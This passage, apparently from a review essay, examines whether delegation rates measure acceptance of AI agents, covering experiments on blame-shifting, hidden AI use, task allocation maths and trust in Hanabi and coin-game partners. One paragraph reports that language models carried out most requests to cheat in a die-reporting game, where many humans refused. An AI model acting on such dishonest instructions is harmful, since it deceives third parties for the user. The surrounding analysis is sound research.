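A manager who lets a program choose whom to dismiss may hope that people will blame the program. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university did ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For about half of them the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made errors as often as the participants did. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money if it was right.

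Participants also judged the person who had made this decision on their behalf. Before learning what had happened, they stated how much they would add to or deduct from that person's pay, up to €4, for success and failure, with and without delegation. On average, they gave a small reward even after a failure. This reward averaged 85 cents if the decision-maker had used their own wrong answer and €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm and it was wrong, a significant difference (*p* = 0.041). When the agent was another person, the corresponding rewards were 73 and 83 cents, and the difference was not significant.

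Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine shields people from punishment better than delegating to another person. Delegating reduced punishment by about 44 cents with the algorithm and 10 cents with a human agent, but only the first reduction was statistically significant. This does not show that the two reductions differ. The reported *p*-values imply a standard error of about 27 cents for the 35-cent gap between them, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

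Participants did not clearly take advantage of this protection. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56.2 per cent did so, compared with 46.1 per cent of those who could delegate to a person (*p* = 0.28). This difference is compatible with anything from 6 points less delegation to the algorithm to 26 points more. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that people delegate to machines to avoid blame, but it was too small to rule this out. The number of errors people thought they had made in the puzzles did predict delegation. Each additional error raised the odds of delegating by about half, which is the effect of self-confidence again.

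If people delegate to escape blame, the delegation rate will overstate acceptability, because even a poor agent can serve as a scapegoat. Fear of blame can also make the rate understate acceptability. Feier and colleagues point out that others might consider it careless to leave a task with serious consequences to a machine, and they cite concerns that people will be blamed for machine failures they could not control. Someone who expects this will keep a task she would otherwise have given to the agent. Researchers could detect either bias by running the same task with the same agent, with and without a stage at which others can punish the decision-maker. Any change in delegation would then be due to expected blame.

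### Getting a dishonest result without asking for it

Delegation can also let people profit from dishonesty without having to ask for it explicitly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people see ten rolls of a die and report the numbers. They earn one cent for each point they report, so a person who sees a 2 and reports a 6 earns four extra cents.

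In the first experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had to use a simple program. Those with a program either wrote a rule for each number, chose a set of example reports to train it on, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported for themselves. Among those using a program, the share who asked for honest reports fell as the instructions they had to give became less exact, from about 75 per cent with rules to 50 per cent with examples and 15 per cent with the dial.

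The second experiment, with 801 people, matters more for delegation as a measure because participants who had a program could choose whether to use it. About half delegated whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so with examples or the dial, which made it easier to cheat without saying so. People who chose to delegate were about as honest as those who had been obliged to use the program, which suggests that cheats were not especially keen to delegate.

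The opportunity to cheat changed what people asked the program to do, but apparently not how many people used it. Out of 100 people offered rules, about 50 would delegate, and 12 or 13 of those would ask for some cheating. Out of 100 offered the dial, about 50 would also delegate, but 42 or 43 of those would ask for cheating. The delegation rate alone would not show this difference.

People might still be drawn to a dishonest agent when they can gain more than a few cents. In further experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for four language models that have since been superseded. In the die game, the models carried out most requests for full cheating, while about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly. When people chose agents based on their past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely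 to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

This motive would make delegation overstate acceptability in the ordinary sense, because people would be choosing the agent because it will cheat. Researchers could address this by offering the same agent in two versions, one of which can only report honestly. Anyone who delegates to the unrestricted version but not to the honest one presumably wants the dishonesty. Paying people for accurate reports would also remove the motive.

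Many people may delegate without much liking it. After writing instructions for human and machine agents and also doing the task themselves, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. This figure does not show that anyone delegated reluctantly, because these participants were not the people who had the choice in the second experiment, and they gave instructions in a different way. It is still a reason to ask people whether they would delegate again, since a first choice may depend a good deal on novelty.

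### Hiding the use of AI

Someone may be happy to let an AI write a message of condolence but not want the recipient to know. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied how disclosure affects delegation in five two-player economic games. The 2,905 participants played for money in games that test, for example, whether people trust a partner or divide a sum fairly. In some versions, one player could let ChatGPT decide for them. Under transparent delegation, the other player could respond differently to a decision by ChatGPT than to one by the person, but under opaque delegation they could not tell which it was.

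People had some reason to keep their delegation to an AI secret. In the trust game, 74 per cent of players trusted a human partner, but 62 per cent did so when ChatGPT decided for that partner. Players also cooperated less and offered less money when they knew they were dealing with the AI. When they did not know whether they were dealing with a person or the AI, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate.

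Despite this penalty, secrecy increased delegation only from 38 to 41 per cent, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.010 in a one-sided test, after correction for multiple tests). Participants also rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than hidden delegation (2.48 against 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 4). Fear of other people's reactions therefore seems to have held back only a few people in these games. It might matter more between friends or colleagues, who have to keep dealing with each other afterwards.

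If others can see that a person has used an AI and might disapprove, the delegation rate will tend to understate how acceptable that person finds the AI. Secrecy removes this bias but may introduce the opposite one, because it lets people take credit for work they did not do. A student might hand in an AI-written essay that she considers worse than her own just to save time. To separate these motives, researchers could compare open and hidden delegation with a third version of the task that affects nobody else and earns no credit from others. Neither disapproval nor the chance to deceive others would affect the rate in that version.

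Dvorak and colleagues' results also suggest that a better opinion of an AI does not always lead people to delegate to it more often. Some participants answered seven questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided in line with their answers. People thought the personalised AI matched the other player's own decisions better than the standard one did (1.94 against 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 4), but they delegated their own decisions to it no more often (39 per cent against 40). If they thought their own AI had improved in the same way, their higher opinion of it did not make them use it more.

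## When handing over control raises or lowers team performance

Handing over control raises team performance when people give the agent tasks it does better than they do, and lowers it when they hand over tasks they do better themselves. A delegation rate measures how much people hand over but not how well they choose which tasks to hand over, so two teams with the same rate can get very different results.

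### The amount of delegation and the choice of tasks

Half the letters arriving at an office are complaints and half are refund claims. A clerk answers 90 per cent of the complaints correctly but only 50 per cent of the claims. An agent gets 60 per cent of the complaints right and all of the claims. The clerk can divide the letters in several ways:

| Who answers what | Complaints right | Claims right | All letters right |
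|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk answers everything | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Agent answers everything | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Agent gets the claims, clerk keeps the complaints | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Agent gets a random half of each | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent gets the complaints, clerk keeps the claims | 60% | 50% | 55% |

In each of the last three rows, the clerk delegates half the letters, yet the team's accuracy ranges from 55 to 95 per cent.

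A short derivation separates the amount of delegation from the choice of tasks. For each kind of task, let *d* be the chance that the person delegates it, *a* the agent's accuracy and *h* the person's own. As with the airport officer's bags, delegation changes the accuracy on that kind by *d*(*a* − *h*). Over all kinds of task, weighted by how common they are,

gain over the human alone = average of *d*(*a* − *h*)

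The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

gain over the human alone = average *d* × average (*a* − *h*) + covariance of *d* with (*a* − *h*)

The first term depends on how much the person delegates, and the second on how well they choose what to delegate. In the office, the agent is 30 points worse than the clerk on complaints and 50 points better on claims, an average lead of 10 points. Delegating half the letters contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, however the clerk chooses them. The second term, the covariance, adds 20 points with perfect sorting, adds nothing with random sorting, and subtracts 20 points with reversed sorting. Adding both terms to the clerk's own 70 per cent gives team scores of 95, 75 and 55 per cent.

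If a new display makes the clerk like the agent better and she hands it another tenth of her letters, chosen at random, accuracy rises by only 1 percentage point. With a weaker agent, accuracy would fall, which may be why the informed players in the second Overcooked experiment scored worse. Delegating more can lower accuracy even with a good agent. If the clerk already divides the letters perfectly between herself and the agent, delegating everything would reduce accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent.

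A similar formula compares the team with the agent working alone:

gain over the agent alone = (1 − average *d*) × average (*h* − *a*) + covariance of *d* with (*a* − *h*)

The covariance is unchanged, but the first term is now negative whenever the agent is better on average. In that case, the team can outperform the agent only by choosing well when to hand over control.

### What the formula leaves out

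The formula assumes that one person's or agent's work does not affect another's. That holds when people work through a pile of letters, but not when two cooks share a small kitchen, where they can get in each other's way or both go to fetch the same onion. In such work, the result depends on coordination as well as on who does which step.

It also leaves out checking. A clerk who reads every reply before posting it may catch some of the agent's mistakes, so that the team does better than *a* on the letters she delegates. But if writing a reply takes her five minutes and checking one takes four, delegation saves her only a minute per letter. Checking less carefully may save more time but let more mistakes through.

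Learning is also missing, because *a*, *h* and *d* are fixed. But the clerk may discover after a few weeks that the agent handles complaints badly, and stop delegating them. She may also forget the refund rules through lack of practice, which lowers *h* and makes the agent look more valuable than it was at first. There is little research on such long-term changes. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies and found that most concerned roles, coordination and team development, while few dealt with how teams improve over the long term.

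### Choosing which images to hand over

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on how well people choose what to delegate. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest. The finding that people struggled to know what to delegate is less likely to be out of date.

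Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes the experiments in full. In the first, 449 online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects by choosing among ten labels, and earned 5 cents for each correct answer. Some could delegate photographs to the AI, whose accuracy they knew. People working alone got 71.7 per cent right and the AI alone 77.0 per cent. People who could delegate got 74.0 per cent, which was not significantly better than working alone (*p* = 0.12) and was worse than leaving everything to the AI.

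The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the AI passed a photograph to the human whenever its confidence score fell below 71.7 per cent, the average human accuracy. Accuracy reached 87.0 per cent, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. The researchers simulated this delegation after the workers had classified all 100 photographs, substituting the AI's answers for the ones it would have kept, so the result leaves out any difficulties in coordinating. It also depended on the AI's confidence scores being realistic; they averaged 76.9 per cent, almost exactly its accuracy.

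A second experiment, with 453 workers, tested whether people delegated badly because they did not know a good rule. One group received no advice. The researchers advised another group to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain, and for a third group the computer enforced this rule by using the certainty that workers reported. Applying the decomposition to the published averages gives the following estimates, with the 71.7 per cent from the first experiment as the human baseline:

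| Group | Delegation rate | Accuracy | Gain over humans alone | Due to amount | Due to choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13% | 74.8% | 3.1 points | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Rule explained | 34% | 76.7% | 5.0 points | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Rule enforced | 34% | 77.5% | 5.8 points | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Explaining the rule raised the delegation rate from 13 to 34 per cent but improved accuracy by only 1.9 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.21). An employer who looked only at the delegation rate might overestimate how well the training had worked.

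People chose which photographs to delegate much less well than they could have, but probably better than at random. If they had handed over exactly the photographs they would have got wrong, the team would have scored about 89.9 per cent with a delegation rate of 28 per cent. Those who learned the rule delegated more than 28 per cent and scored 13 points lower. Random delegation would have given zero in the last column. The estimate of 2.4 points for the group without advice is uncertain, because the baseline comes from different workers and the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The estimates for the other two groups are more clearly above zero.

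Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor choices to a lack of metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one knows. Among photographs that at least 70 per cent of people could classify, workers delegated the harder ones more often. Among more difficult photographs, neither delegation nor reported certainty was related to difficulty. Workers still had some metaknowledge, although it was weak. When workers without advice kept a photograph, they were right 43 per cent of the time at the lowest of four levels of certainty and 87 per cent at the highest.

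The researchers also conclude that people were not reluctant to use the AI, because they delegated more once they knew the rule. An experiment the researchers ran in early 2021 makes this doubtful. It repeated the original task with new workers, who did much worse, averaging 53 per cent with the option to delegate. The AI scored more than 20 points higher, yet half of these workers delegated at most one photograph in a hundred. They may have been overconfident or inattentive, but willing users would surely have delegated more often.

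### Delegates in a game of shared risk

Groups can do better when agents act for their members, even if the members would rather act for themselves. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six played a game that resembles paying to prevent a shared disaster. Each player starts with 40 units of money and puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Each player would prefer that the others pay to meet the target.

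In one version, every player chose one of five programs at the start and then watched it play. The programs always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, paid when the others had been generous, or paid when the others had fallen short. In another version, players set the rules of their own program. The researchers compared both with groups of people who played for themselves, and with mixed groups of three people and three programs:

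| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Programs chosen from five | 15 | 87% |
| Programs set up by the players | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

With so few groups, the programs' advantage could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.36 for the first two rows. Combining the two kinds of program lowers it only to about 0.20.

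If the advantage is real, the decomposition does not explain it, because no payment is right or wrong by itself. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program works as a commitment. Someone who has chosen a program that pays 2 units every round cannot change her payment in round six because another player paid nothing. Handing over control may therefore help a group even if the agent makes no better decisions than the person would, because the person can't change her mind. Most players chose programs that were good for the group, and fewer chose the program that never paid than a model based on human play had predicted.

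Most participants nevertheless said that if they played again they would rather make the decisions themselves, although more of those who had set up their own program were willing to delegate again. Performance and acceptance diverged in the opposite direction from the Overcooked result, since delegation apparently improved the outcome but players had little enthusiasm for it. Players also had another reason to be dissatisfied, because payoffs varied more when programs played, so they reached the target more often but with greater inequality.

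People may judge an agent's contribution poorly. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the human players thought that people had paid more than the programs, though the programs had paid very slightly more. This result rests on only 15 players, but it is another reason not to treat ratings of an agent's contribution as a record of what the agent did.

### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

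People in that game had to use a program, whereas *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let people decide each turn whether to use an AI, and compared three ways of offering it. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two decided whether to accept. Players received a bonus based on how much their holdings gained in value.

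Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Using the help was always optional, and the other players could not see who was using it.

The researchers scored each group by the share of the maximum possible gain it achieved. They compared these scores with a benchmark of 0.537, the average for 72 all-human groups in an earlier experiment.

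| Form of help | Would choose it for another game | Proposals made with it | Change in group score | *p*, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | +0.006 | 0.89 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +0.026 | 0.51 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +0.084 | 0.03 |
| None | 21% | – | – | – |

People preferred the advisor, but groups using it did no better than the earlier all-human groups. Only the delegate seemed to raise the score. Zhu and colleagues call this effect significant in their abstract, but the *p*-value rises to 0.10 after correction for testing three forms of help. Individual players also did better by about 0.028 in games with the delegate, compared with a human average of 0.179, but this was not significant either (*p* = 0.07 before correction and 0.20 after). Because the all-human groups came from an earlier experiment, the comparison is also weaker than one between randomly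 assigned groups, although the researchers matched the recruitment, pay and interface.

The gain is also suspiciously large. In simulations, all-agent groups scored 0.595, only 0.058 more than the human groups. Players delegated about half of their proposals and a quarter of their replies to other people's proposals, so random delegation should have produced at most half of that lead, or roughly 0.03. The estimated gain of 0.084 would mean that partly automated groups outperformed fully automated ones. That is possible if people delegated the turns they would have played badly. But the standard error is 0.04, so the true gain could well be the 0.03 expected from random delegation.

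Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter", meaning that players with an advisor or coach ignored or weakened good suggestions. Players did filter some suggestions. They changed 29 per cent of the proposals they requested from the advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, players kept their original decision to accept or decline an offer 96 per cent of the time, even when the model recommended the opposite.

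However, filtering does not explain the difference between advisor and delegate well. Accepted trades that began with the AI created almost the same joint gain, 3.20 with the advisor and 3.29 with the delegate. Trades that people proposed unaided differed more, creating 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. The researchers think the delegate's offers may have improved the trades available to everyone. They also acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play unaided in delegate games. In the decomposition, that self-selection would be a gain from good choices about what to delegate.

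The time limit also gave players with a delegate an advantage. Each proposal had a 60-second limit, and the model took about 10 seconds to answer, so players with an advisor or coach had less time to read the advice and act on it. Without a deadline, checking the advice would have been less of a disadvantage.

The first two columns of the table give the most useful comparison for measuring acceptability by delegation. When the only alternative was to act unaided, people handed about half of their proposals to the delegate. When they could choose among all the forms of help, fewer than one in five wanted the delegate. The 49 per cent delegation rate is therefore evidence that people found the delegate tolerable, but it gives little idea of whether they would choose it over the same model as an advisor.

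### Advertisements made with an agent

Real work often has several parts that matter, and an agent may be good at one and poor at another. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 2,234 people had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired them with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Both kinds of partner could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures. Participants did not learn which kind they had until afterwards, though 94.5 per cent of those with an agent guessed correctly.

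Ju and Aral define delegation as the partner's share of the text, counted in characters. When the partner was an agent, this share averaged 58 per cent. Between two people it always averages 50 per cent, because their shares add up to 100. The count covers writing only, and a person who rewrites every sentence of the agent's draft will appear to have delegated less than one who posts it unread.

Participants with an agent submitted about 50 per cent more advertisements each. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower, and said they were about equally likely to click on either set. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two sets did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report.

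Teams with an agent produced better text, but teams with a human partner produced better pictures. Each extra point of text quality went with about 3.5 per cent more clicks, so the better text should have raised the click rate by around 1 per cent, which was hard to detect in the overall click rate. Anyone who looked only at that overall rate would conclude that the choice of partner made no difference, and miss the possibility of giving the text to the agent and the pictures to a person.

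Among people with an agent, text scored about 0.30 points higher for quality when the agent did all the writing than when it did none. The rise in the share of writing delegated, from 50 to 58 per cent, would therefore account for only about 0.02 of the 0.32-point improvement. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the quality of the agent's writing. People who delegated more also produced fewer advertisements, and their texts were more alike. These comparisons are correlational, since the researchers did not assign how much anyone delegated.

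After participants praised the agent's work in the chat, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise for a human partner was not followed by a similar rise. This is consistent with people handing over more to an agent whose work they like, but participants may also just have praised the agent during a stretch when it was doing well.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it lacks the baseline needed for the decomposition and cannot show whether an agent made people more productive than they would have been on their own.

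### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. To make different tasks comparable, the paper expressed differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. On average, the combination beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of humans alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

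Whether the combination beat both humans alone and the AI alone depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. The combination outperformed humans by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 per cent on the birds alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

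That explanation may be right, but the decomposition produces the same pattern even if people choose equally well in both cases. Suppose people follow the AI in a quarter of cases, and that good choices are worth 5 points. If the AI is 10 points better on average, the team's result compared with the AI alone is

0.75 × (−10) + 5 = −2.5 points

If the person is 10 points better, the result compared with the person alone is

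0.25 × (−10) + 5 = +2.5 points

The effect on team performance may change sign only because people kept most of the decisions, which lowers performance more when they are weaker than the AI. This is plausible because in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

For the same reason, the 2024 averages are mostly about advice and only indirectly about delegation. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their four results averaged 0.22 above the better party, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether dividing the work helps or harms performance.

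In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The tasks and participants differ from those in the earlier analysis, so the larger shortfall does not show that people now work less well with AI. But the broad pattern is the same, even with a different technology and an almost entirely new set of studies.

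Human-AI teams gained more in experiments where the human and the AI divided the labour than in other experiments, compared with both humans alone (*p* = 0.005) and the better of the two alone (*p* = 0.031). We would expect this if the choice of tasks matters, though the same comparison was not significant in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide labour may differ from the others in other ways.

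People might choose better if they could see how their choices turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 averages and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When participants got this feedback, human–AI combinations averaged 0.12 above the better of the human or AI alone. Without it, they averaged 0.17 below, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output, with combinations averaging 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out afterwards whether the explanations were good.

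None of those papers varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Fügener and colleagues did so in 2021 by showing one group the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. Feedback made practically no difference. Accuracy was 54.4 per cent with it and 53.4 per cent without, and the delegation rate was 12.4 per cent with it and 12.0 per cent without. However, those workers hardly used the AI at all, which limits what the result can show. They may also have had little to learn from a hundred assorted photographs. A clerk whose letters fall into two obvious kinds would find it much easier to notice which kind the agent gets wrong.

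## Trusted and preferred teammates compared by their measured results

People often trust or prefer one AI teammate over another without getting measurably better results with it. Their opinions tend to match the results when agents differ greatly in quality, and to diverge from them when the difference is small or hard to see. People can also misjudge their results. In one trial, software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had probably slowed them down.

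### Liked and disliked partners in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to stack cards in the right order, for a score of up to 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in a partner's hand. A player therefore has to work out what a partner means by each hint.

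*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) follows up a smaller experiment from 2021. In that experiment, 29 people played three games with each of two programs, without knowing which was which. One program followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions, and the other had learned the game through reinforcement learning. Scores with the two programs did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71), but people preferred the rule-based program, trusted it more and thought it was the better player.

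Some participants preferred the program they scored lower with. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the learned program. Over three games, they scored totals of 57, 68 and 70 with it and 28, 48 and 35 with the rule-based program, yet all three gave the rule-based program the strongest preference the scale allowed. These were the learned program's best games, so they are not typical, but they show that people may not prefer a teammate even when they score much higher with it.

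The way the learned program played seems to have put people off. After it failed to act on several hints, one player complained that it just threw the information away. Novices rated the two programs about equally, but experienced players rated the learned one far lower than novices did. Someone who knows the usual conventions will notice when a partner breaks them, even if the game ends well.

In the 2025 experiment, 241 people played four games with each of two programs drawn from a set of eight. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner that helped them score. After each set of games, they rated the program on teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding, and Siu and colleagues added these answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

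Game scores and teamwork ratings were weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.35 when the agents included a program that played at random and 0.20 when that program was left out. Without it, ten extra points in the game went with only two extra points of teamwork rating. People can tell good partners from bad ones more easily when quality varies more, so an experiment that compares only competent agents will tend to find a weaker link between ratings and scores.

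Obvious blunders seemed to matter more to a program's rating than its score did. In Siu and colleagues' model, a program's rating was nine points lower for each additional percentage point in how often it discarded a card it could identify as playable. Excluding the random program, these rates differed by only about half a percentage point, so the model implies a gap of about 4.5 rating points between the programs that made this mistake least and most often. In the same model, a gap that large would correspond to a score difference of about 22 points. But with only seven programs besides the random one, any feature that happened to distinguish the popular ones would look important.

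The larger experiment also weakens the idea that people dislike learned agents as such. The rule-based program from 2021 and the learned program it was compared with received similar teamwork ratings this time, perhaps because about two-thirds of the 2021 players were experienced. Some newer learned programs, designed to rely less on private conventions, received some of the highest ratings and also scored very well when playing with copies of themselves.

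### Noisy scores and perceived warmth

A score from a few games may be poor evidence about a partner. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) compared such scores with people's impressions of their partners in three studies with 501 participants. Pairs of players moved around a small room collecting coins of two colours. In the first study, every coin earned its collector one point, but if it was the partner's colour, the partner lost two.

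The researchers trained selfish programs, which took any coin, and cooperative ones, which mostly left their partner's coins alone. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing about half of its moves with random ones. After each game, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the program was.

In the first study, 101 people played with all four programs and compared them in pairs. The difference in a participant's own score explained about 36 per cent of the variation in preference, and ratings of the programs' warmth and competence explained about 44 per cent. A second study with 99 people changed the rewards so that nobody could lose points, and these ratings again predicted preference better than score did.

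The third study came closer to measuring delegation, because its 301 participants played one game with one program and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Score explained about 10 per cent of the variation in this choice, and impressions about 24 per cent. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would keep the partner. This supports the view that a free choice to work with an agent reflects what people think of it, although participants had rated the program just before choosing and may have wanted their choice to match their ratings.

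Luck helps to explain why score predicted so little after a single game. The room had 121 squares, a game lasted 300 steps, and a coin appeared on each square with a probability of 0.0005 per step. That gives

121 × 300 × 0.0005 ≈ 18 coins per game

or about nine in each colour, with a standard deviation of about three. A player could therefore do badly with an excellent partner simply because few coins appeared. Seeing the partner walk past one's own coins is much better evidence of how it will behave in the next game.

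A standard formula shows how much weight a score deserves. If partners' true average scores have variance *V*(partner), and luck adds variance *V*(luck) to each game, then after *n* games a sensible person should attribute to the partner this share of any unusually high or low average:

weight = *V*(partner) / (*V*(partner) + *V*(luck) / *n*)

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for differences between partners and 6 points for luck in each game. The variances are 4 and 36, so after three games the weight on a partner's average score is 4 / (4 + 36/3), or 25 per cent. After 30 games it is 77 per cent. People who largely ignore the score in a short experiment may therefore be judging reasonably, and their opinions might follow results more closely over months of work.

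Judgements of warmth also partly reflected results, because a cooperative program left its partner more coins. People who chose such a program were therefore not giving up points for warmth. McKee and colleagues also used each participant's own score, whereas team performance would be the pair's combined score. Their finding shows that impressions help predict which partner people choose, beyond what a noisy personal score predicts, but it does not establish that people prefer partners who make the team worse.

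The researchers were surprised that, among equally warm programs, people in the first two studies slightly preferred those they considered less competent. In the third study, perceived competence made no significant difference. The game probably explains much of this, because an efficient selfish partner takes more of the other player's coins than a clumsy one. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish program to the efficient one.

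### Agreement, comfort and workload

People can also come to trust an agent more when it shares their priorities. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 54 students who searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a robot adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which reduced health if a gunman was there. Participants could ignore the advice.

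The right choice depended on how much a person valued health relative to time. One version of the adviser used fixed priorities. A second learned the participant's priorities from their choices but still used its own, and a third learned and adopted the participant's priorities. Each participant worked with all three. The researchers calculated performance from the health and time remaining, weighted by the priorities the participant had stated before the mission.

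In the first experiment, with 30 people, the adviser began with a good estimate of what students usually wanted, based on earlier data. In the second, with 24 people, it began without one. The table leaves out the adviser that learned without adapting, whose results were mostly close to those of the fixed adviser.

| Average result | Good estimate, fixed | Good estimate, adapting | No estimate, fixed | No estimate, adapting |
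|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Without a good initial estimate, adapting raised trust by more than one standard deviation, and participants followed more of the advice. Performance rose by 5.7 points, which was not significant. If each person's scores in two missions correlate at about 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse to 13 points better, so Bhat and Shi's description of performance as unchanged is too strong.

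When the initial estimate was good, adapting could improve little. Trust hardly changed, and the apparent fall in performance was not significant. But participants said they were less willing to rely on the adapting adviser in future than on the fixed one, perhaps because small changes in its advice made it less predictable.

For the fixed adviser, by contrast, trust and performance moved together across the two experiments. With the good estimate, trust was 0.73 and performance 61.5. Without it, trust was 0.42 and performance 45.9. The performance gap of nearly 16 points is more than three standard errors. The comparison is less secure because different students took part in the two experiments, but it again suggests that opinions follow results when agents differ enough.

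Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, found the same rise in trust with 12 students and no good initial estimate. They conclude that performance improved too, but report results only for trust and agreement. Because they were still collecting data, these students may be among the 24 in the later experiment, so the two results should not count as independent.

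Trust might rise more than performance because an adviser that shares a person's priorities will more often recommend what that person would have done anyway. Such advice is easy to accept, but it changes fewer decisions and so can improve the result less. It could still help in this task because the adviser had information about the sites that participants lacked.

In the second experiment, the adapting adviser also reduced participants' workload by about 7 points out of 100 and made them less frustrated, which the performance score did not measure. A person who gets the same result with less effort has a good reason to prefer that adviser. Comfort and effort matter to anyone who has to work with an agent all day, so preferring an adviser that does not improve the score is not necessarily a mistake.

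However, lower workload does not explain every preference. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, players clearly preferred the rule-based program but were split on which program required more mental effort. Some said the learned program took little effort because they had given up trying to cooperate with it, so a low workload rating does not always indicate smooth teamwork.

### Crediting an agent for one's own success

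Trusting teams may perform better for reasons other than their trust. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, examined the link between trust and performance in 22 teams that flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In each team, two participants served as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was an artificial agent, but it was an experimenter imitating one with a restricted vocabulary.

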